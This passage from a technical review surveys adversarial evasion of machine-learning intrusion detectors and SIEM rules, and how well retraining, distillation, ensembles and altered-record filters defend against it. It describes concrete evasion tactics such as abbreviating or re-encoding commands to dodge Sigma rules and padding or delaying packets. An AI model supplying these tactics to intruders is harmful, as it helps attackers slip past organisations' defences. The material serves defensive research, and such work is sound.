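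| Detector | Before the attack | Same day's model | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Convolutional neural network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |

(The convolutional network looks robust here because its errors were mainly false alarms. The attack altered harmless records too, and accuracy fell to 58%.)

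One day's retraining restored most of the lost recall. Part of this recovery may be specific to the data, because an attack built against yesterday's model is a transfer attack on today's, and transfer attacks in Alatawi's experiment still got 56% of altered records past classifiers of quite different types. The support vector machine went from catching nothing to catching everything, so it must have changed a great deal overnight. The retraining test doesn't separate the effect of retraining from the differences between the days, and it includes neither random forests nor kNN.

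Retraining protects only against attacks that depend on outdated knowledge of the model. elShehaby and Matrawy expect it to make little difference to blind changes, which they consider the most practical kind of attack. Delays and padding like those in the Modbus study are blind changes. Retraining may therefore stop more sophisticated attackers but not simpler ones.

### Rewritten commands and detection rules

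Companies often collect logs from all their machines in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which searches them for signs of attack. Most of these searches use rules written by experts. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, in *You Cannot Escape Me*, examined 292 rules from Sigma, a public collection that many organisations use. All 292 apply to the records Windows logs when a program starts, and most search for certain text in the command that started it.

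Suppose a rule looks for the text "--delete-logs" after a program's name. If the program also accepts "-d" as an abbreviation, an intruder can delete the logs without triggering the rule. The command log is accurate and complete, but the rule doesn't cover the abbreviation.

For each rule, the researchers first tried to trigger it on a Windows 10 machine, then looked for a command that did exactly the same thing without triggering that rule or any new one. They succeeded completely for 110 rules and partly for 19, which together make up 44% of the rules. Another 51 may be vulnerable, but the researchers couldn't confirm this, mostly because they lacked the software or the time. Every evasion inserted ignored characters into the command or replaced, omitted, reordered or re-encoded parts of it.

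This is better evidence of a working evasion than the traffic experiments provide, because the researchers looked for commands with the same effect as the original. But it concerns fixed rules, and a classifier that weighs many words might still recognise a command after one word changes.

### A classifier for the commands that rules miss

Uetz and colleagues tested that idea with AMIDES, which runs alongside the rules. It removes quotation marks and similar characters from a command, splits it into words, drops long numbers and gives rare words more weight. A support vector machine then classifies the command as closer to the text of the rules or to the company's ordinary commands. The rules serve as the malicious training examples, so nobody has to collect real attacks.

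The ordinary commands came from the Windows machines of an organisation with more than 50,000 users. The researchers recorded 155 million program starts over four weeks and checked them for attacks. They trained AMIDES on the first two weeks and tested it on the last two weeks plus 512 rewritten commands from their rule analysis. AMIDES flagged 358 of the 512, a recall of 70%, and none of the 74 million ordinary events.

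Lowering the threshold would have raised recall to 75%, but only about one alert in ten would have been real. It would have produced about 26 more detections but also roughly 3,500 false alerts in two weeks, because ordinary events outnumbered the rewritten commands 145,000 to one.

The absence of false alerts may not carry over to other machines. The recorded computers mainly ran a remotely controlled browser and viewers for documents and images, and only 266 different program names appeared across all four weeks. System administrators use many of the same tools as intruders, so their commands would be harder to tell apart from attacks.

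Recall also fell when the researchers added 10% to 30% of the rewritten commands to AMIDES's supposedly harmless training examples, although AMIDES still detected many of the other rewritten commands without false alerts. AMIDES might therefore miss an intruder's commands if a company trains it on unchecked logs that already contain them.

The test commands were rewritten to get past the rules, not AMIDES, so the 70% doesn't measure AMIDES's robustness to evasion. Uetz and colleagues mention an obvious way to attack AMIDES, by adding words that are common in ordinary commands. They consider it difficult because an intruder has only one chance to avoid an alarm, and they leave it to future work. An intruder could use the public rules and the published program to build a substitute for AMIDES, but would still have to guess what the company's ordinary commands look like.

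### Evidence from deployed classifiers

None of the experiments described so far involved a real intruder evading a deployed classifier of firewall or system logs. Uetz and colleagues looked for reliable data on how often intruders evade even the simpler SIEM rules and found none. elShehaby and Matrawy cite researchers from universities and companies who couldn't identify a real attacker who computes gradients.

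This gap is weak evidence that such evasions are rare. A successful evasion produces no alarm, so the defender learns of it only if something else exposes the intrusion. Even then, investigators would have to work out whether the intruder had altered the activity on purpose. Uetz and colleagues point out that an intruder can evade a rule by accident, by writing a command in a way the rule's author hadn't expected. The same could happen with a classifier.

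Attackers in a neighbouring field have deliberately evaded a deployed classifier by cropping and blurring images, according to the phishing study that NIST cites. Such edits are much more like padding a packet or abbreviating a command than like PGD. If intruders do evade log classifiers, they probably use similarly simple changes, which makes the Modbus results more relevant to practice than most of the larger losses measured on edited features.

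## Defences: how much of the lost accuracy retraining and filtering recover

Retraining a tree-based classifier on evasive records has recovered between none and about 60% of the accuracy lost to an attack. In the experiment with the most detailed figures, retraining lowered accuracy on ordinary data by less than one percentage point, but even a drop that small can mean thousands of extra false alarms per million records. An ensemble trained to recognise altered records missed only 3% of them, but it was tested only on the attack methods used in its training, and the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

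### Retraining a model that has no gradient

Adversarial training adds evasive records to the training data with their true labels, so that the classifier learns to flag them. Ideally, it would find the settings $\theta$ of the classifier $f_\theta$ that minimise the loss $L$ under the worst allowed change $\boldsymbol\delta$ to each record:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\boldsymbol\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(\mathbf{x}_i+\boldsymbol\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

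Here $y_i$ is the true label of record $\mathbf{x}_i$. In a neural network, the gradient of the loss helps to find the worst change to a record and to adjust the weights. A random forest has no useful gradient, so researchers find harmful changes by black-box search and then train a new forest on the original data plus the changed records.

Suppose a random forest flags uploads above 5,000 bytes, and a search finds that a malicious upload altered to 4,900 bytes gets through. Retraining with this record labelled "attack" may lower the cut-off to 4,800. The retrained forest then catches the altered upload, but it also flags harmless uploads between 4,800 and 5,000 bytes, and the attacker can try 4,700.

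Rajhans and Khawarev used Square Attack to alter training records by up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. They added enough altered copies to enlarge the training set by a quarter, then retrained their random forests and XGBoost models. The table shows the Robustness Index (RI) under Square Attack. The last column is the gain divided by the original loss, which is the accuracy without an attack minus the RI before retraining.

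| Data | Classifier | RI before | RI after | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.769 | 0.720 | None; the loss grew by a quarter |
| | XGBoost | 0.372 | 0.755 | 63% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.184 | 0.340 | 20% |
| | XGBoost | 0.299 | 0.374 | 11% |

The large gain for XGBoost on phishing addresses only brought it level with the undefended forest. On network traffic, both classifiers remained easy to evade. On UNSW-NB15, the retrained forest's accuracy was 32% at a budget of 0.167, compared with almost zero for the original forest. At the largest budget, the retrained forest's accuracy was only 7%.

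Rajhans and Khawarev suggest that the phishing forest got worse because the alterations were too large for a model that was already fairly robust, and they recommend choosing the size of the alterations by cross-validation. Chance may also have contributed, because their two published values for the original forest, 0.793 and 0.769, differ by half as much as the drop.

Retraining against one attack didn't reliably help against others. XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 also gained 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump, but the forest gained almost nothing under either. On the phishing data, XGBoost's RI under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928. Perhaps training on the altered copies put more cut-offs close to ordinary records, where ZOO's small steps could cross them.

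### The cost in ordinary accuracy

On unaltered phishing records, retraining lowered XGBoost's accuracy by 0.1 points and the forest's by 0.4. The forest for UNSW-NB15 lost 0.7 points. Adding FGSM examples lowered the ordinary accuracy of the same researchers' neural networks by more, 2% to 4%, but raised their RI by 0.08 to 0.12.

A small loss of accuracy can mean many more false alarms. Half of the phishing records are harmless, so if the forest's 0.4-point loss came entirely from misclassified harmless records, its false-positive rate rose by 0.8 points. On a network where one record in a thousand is an attack, a log classifier with the same increase would raise about 8,000 more false alarms per million records. If the loss came entirely from missed phishing records instead, a log classifier with the same increase in its miss rate would miss about eight more attacks per million records.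 Rajhans and Khawarev don't report which kind of error increased.

Thompson and Suomalainen (2025), in *GAOR*, also found that making classifiers more robust lowers their accuracy. They used a genetic algorithm to create altered records from two network traffic datasets, one from a 5G network, and retrained random forests and XGBoost on these records. They conclude that choosing features to suit the use can reduce this loss.

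They tested their approach with ZOO attacks computed on XGBoost and LightGBM. It is good practice to test with a different method from the one used in training, but ZOO had little effect on most of Rajhans and Khawarev's XGBoost models even without a defence, so a good score against it is weak evidence that retraining worked.

### Training a forest on vote shares

An older experiment used alterations that a real intruder could make more easily. In *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019) used flow records from a university network that included traffic from botnets (groups of infected computers controlled by an attacker). They trained a separate random forest for each of six botnet families. To simulate evasion, they increased the duration by 1 to 120 seconds, the bytes in either direction by 1 to 1,024, or the number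 of packets by 1 to 100, alone and in combination, then recalculated fields such as bytes per second.

Besides ordinary retraining, they tried a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another model's output. A second forest learns to predict the share of trees in the first forest that voted "attack" on each training record. If 69 of 100 trees voted "attack", the record's label for the second forest is 0.69 instead of 1. The researchers hoped that these softer labels would make the forest less sensitive to small changes.

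| Detector | Recall, unaltered | Recall, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 96.8% | 25.7% |
| Retrained with altered records | 97.0% | 49.9% |
| Distilled forest | 97.5% | 51.5% |

Both defences recovered about a third of the lost recall but still missed roughly half of the altered flows. The recovery measured for the retrained forest may be too high, because some test records may also have been in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues added 10% of the altered records to the training data and then tested on the same altered data sets.

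They also tried removing the four fields that the simulated attacker changes. On unaltered traffic, average precision fell from 97.7% to 85.0% and recall from 96.8% to 89.7%, which means roughly seven times as many false alarms. The drop could be even larger for the public firewall file, which contains little besides ports. Removing the four fields may not be enough either, since changing them also changes total bytes and the various rates.

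### A smaller network instead of retraining

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, argue that a simple neural network can be more robust than a deep one with adversarial training. They tested about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, varying the number of layers, the number of features and the activation function, which transforms each unit's output. The best design had one hidden layer, 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero.

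At a budget of 0.5 standard deviations, attacks changed fewer than 30% of this small network's correct labels. They changed more than half for deep ReLU networks that used all 123 features and had undergone adversarial training, and nearly all for deep networks with two other activation functions. But the small network differed from the deep ones in several ways, and the comparison doesn't show whether adversarial training would have made it even more robust.

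The small network may also be easier to evade than these figures suggest. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage largely to gradient masking, where the slope is zero in many places and gives the attack no direction to follow. All three attacks in this experiment (FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD) rely on the slope. An attack that doesn't need it might still succeed, as Square Attack did against XGBoost where ZOO had failed.

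On ordinary traffic, the small network had an accuracy of 99.94% and a precision of 99.10%. An undefended network with four hidden layers and all the features had an accuracy of 100.00%, after rounding, and a precision of 99.96%. Recall was almost the same, so the small network raised more than 20 times as many false alarms. Judging by the published scores, about 6% of the test records were attacks. If only one in a thousand were, precision would be about 63% for the small network and about 97% for the deeper one.

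Using fewer features didn't always help. With 12 features, the networks were easier to evade at some budgets than with 30, and they missed 4% to 5% of the attacks in ordinary traffic. Classifiers of firewall logs may have the same problems, because the public file has only eleven fields.

### Why a vote doesn't protect its members

Combining several classifiers, so that an attacker has to fool most of them, made almost no difference in Alatawi's experiment. A majority vote of nine undefended classifiers from the transfer experiment missed 60% of altered attacks, averaging their probabilities missed 55%, and using another model trained to combine their outputs missed 52%. Used alone, the nine missed about 55% on average, and one of them, LightGBM, missed only about a quarter.

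A majority vote makes attacks that fool few of its classifiers less successful and attacks that fool most of them more successful. If an alteration has an independent 20% chance of fooling each of nine classifiers, it fools a majority 2% of the time, and if the chance is 80%, it fools a majority 98% of the time. Real classifiers don't err independently, but the results follow this pattern. PGD and FGSM, which fooled most of the classifiers, got 98% and 95% of their records past the vote. Two weaker methods, JSMA and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, got 13% and 9% past it.

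Awad, Zakaria and Hassan (2025), in *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness*, combined defences instead of classifier types. Their detector was a neural network that sorted flow records into 15 classes, with an accuracy of 98.1% on unaltered records. They used four defences:

- Adversarial training, with altered records from several attack methods.
- Gaussian augmentation, which adds copies of the training records with random noise.
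- Label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain. With two classes, a label of 1 might become 0.95.
- A denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns to turn altered records back into the originals before the detector sees them.

The table shows accuracy under six attacks. BIM is an iterative form of FGSM.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Gaussian augmentation | Label smoothing | Denoising |
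|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 36% | 78% | 77% | 80% | 80% |
| BIM | 45% | 80% | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| PGD | 46% | 81% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| DeepFool | 53% | 80% | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| FGSM | 54% | 81% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| JSMA | 81% | 81% | 82% | 81% | 81% |

Every defence brought accuracy to around 80%, whatever the attack. Against JSMA, where accuracy was already 81%, the defences made almost no difference. Accuracy may have stayed near 80% because the defended networks score little higher even on unaltered records. Awad and colleagues write that accuracy on unaltered records remains high, but their main results don't include this figure for the defended detector, and they acknowledge that extensive adversarial training can lower it.

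In a pooled test, a majority vote over the four defences reached 84.4%, less than label smoothing alone (85.9%). Taking each defence's confidence into account raised the vote's result to 87.5%, and searching for the best weights gave 86.1%. The researchers don't describe separate data for choosing the weights. If they used the test records to choose them, the 86.1% is too high.

### Recognising altered records

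A detector can also learn to recognise altered records. Alatawi retrained the classifiers with three labels: harmless, ordinary attack and altered attack. Either attack label raises an alarm, so an altered record evades detection only if the classifier labels it harmless. The average share of altered attacks that got through fell from 56% to 25%. The defence worked well against PGD (5% got through) and FGSM (3%) but much less well against ZOO (44%) and the Carlini-Wagner variant (39%), even though the training data included all four. The untrained vote had done better against the Carlini-Wagner variant.

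Alatawi then built ensembles of LightGBM models with the three labels. The ensembles let through 27% of the records altered with ZOO and none of those altered with the other seven methods, which comes to 3% overall.

This improvement doesn't seem to come from flagging more records of every kind. The published scores for LightGBM without a defence imply that it flagged about 6% of harmless records, compared with about 1% for the random forest, which may partly explain why LightGBM caught so many altered attacks. Alatawi gives no false-positive rate for the final ensemble, but the ensemble's balanced accuracy and macro-F1, both 0.98, imply a rate of at most about 2%. If one record in a thousand were an attack, even a 2% rate would mean about 20 false alarms for every correct one.

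The altered records may also have been unusually easy to recognise. Alatawi trained another LightGBM model to identify the method used to alter each one, and it was right 97% of the time, with almost no errors for FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO. These methods evidently leave distinctive traces. For example, if ports 0 to 65,535 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an FGSM shift of 0.01 turns port 443 into port 1,098.35. Genuine port numbers are always whole, so a classifier can learn to recognise records with fractional ones, but an intruder who delays or pads real packets would leave no such trace.

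### Attackers who know about the defence

To test a defence properly, researchers have to let the attacker respond to it. Suppose a detector gives each record a score $g(\mathbf{x})$, a separate filter for altered records gives it a score $h(\mathbf{x})$, and a score of zero or more from either raises an alarm. An informed attacker no longer looks for the lowest $g$ alone but tries to keep both scores below zero:

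$$\min_{\mathbf{x}}\;\max\{g(\mathbf{x}),h(\mathbf{x})\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}^0)\le d_{\max}$$

If the filter looks for fractional port numbers, for example, the attacker rounds them. Few of the experiments included an attacker who could adapt in this way:

| Defence | Tested on attacks not used in training? | Could the attacker adapt to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained trees (Rajhans and Khawarev) | Yes, ZOO and HopSkipJump | Yes, by querying the retrained model |
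| Retrained forest (Apruzzese and colleagues) | No | No, the alterations were fixed in advance |
| Distilled forest (Apruzzese and colleagues) | Yes, it trained on no altered records | No, the alterations were fixed in advance |
| Small network (elShehaby and Matrawy) | Yes, it trained on no altered records | Yes, with full knowledge, but only by following the slope |
| Combined defences (Awad and colleagues) | No | No, the attacker used a substitute and didn't know the defence |
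| Three-label ensemble (Alatawi) | No | No, the attacker used a substitute without the defence |

Alatawi's ensemble had the best score of the defences, but its test was one of the easiest. Alatawi limits the conclusion to the attacks and transfer setting tested, and leaves unseen methods to future work. An informed attacker could train a substitute model with the same three labels and search for malicious records that the substitute classifies as harmless. The test of Debicha and colleagues' filter was similarly easy.

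Rajhans and Khawarev gave their retrained trees a harder test, but Square Attack made only 150 queries per record. More queries, or an exact search with full knowledge of the trees, could find evasions it missed. The retrained forest's 7% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 is therefore, apart from sampling error, an upper limit on its accuracy against the strongest attacker with the same perturbation budget.

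Distillation seemed to protect neural networks until 2017, when Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that got past it. Apruzzese and colleagues consider that result unrealistic for intrusion detection because it assumes an attacker with complete control of the detector, who would have more direct ways to do damage. But an attacker can know how a defence works without controlling the detector, especially if the defence's design is public, and nobody tested the distilled forest against such an attacker in these experiments.
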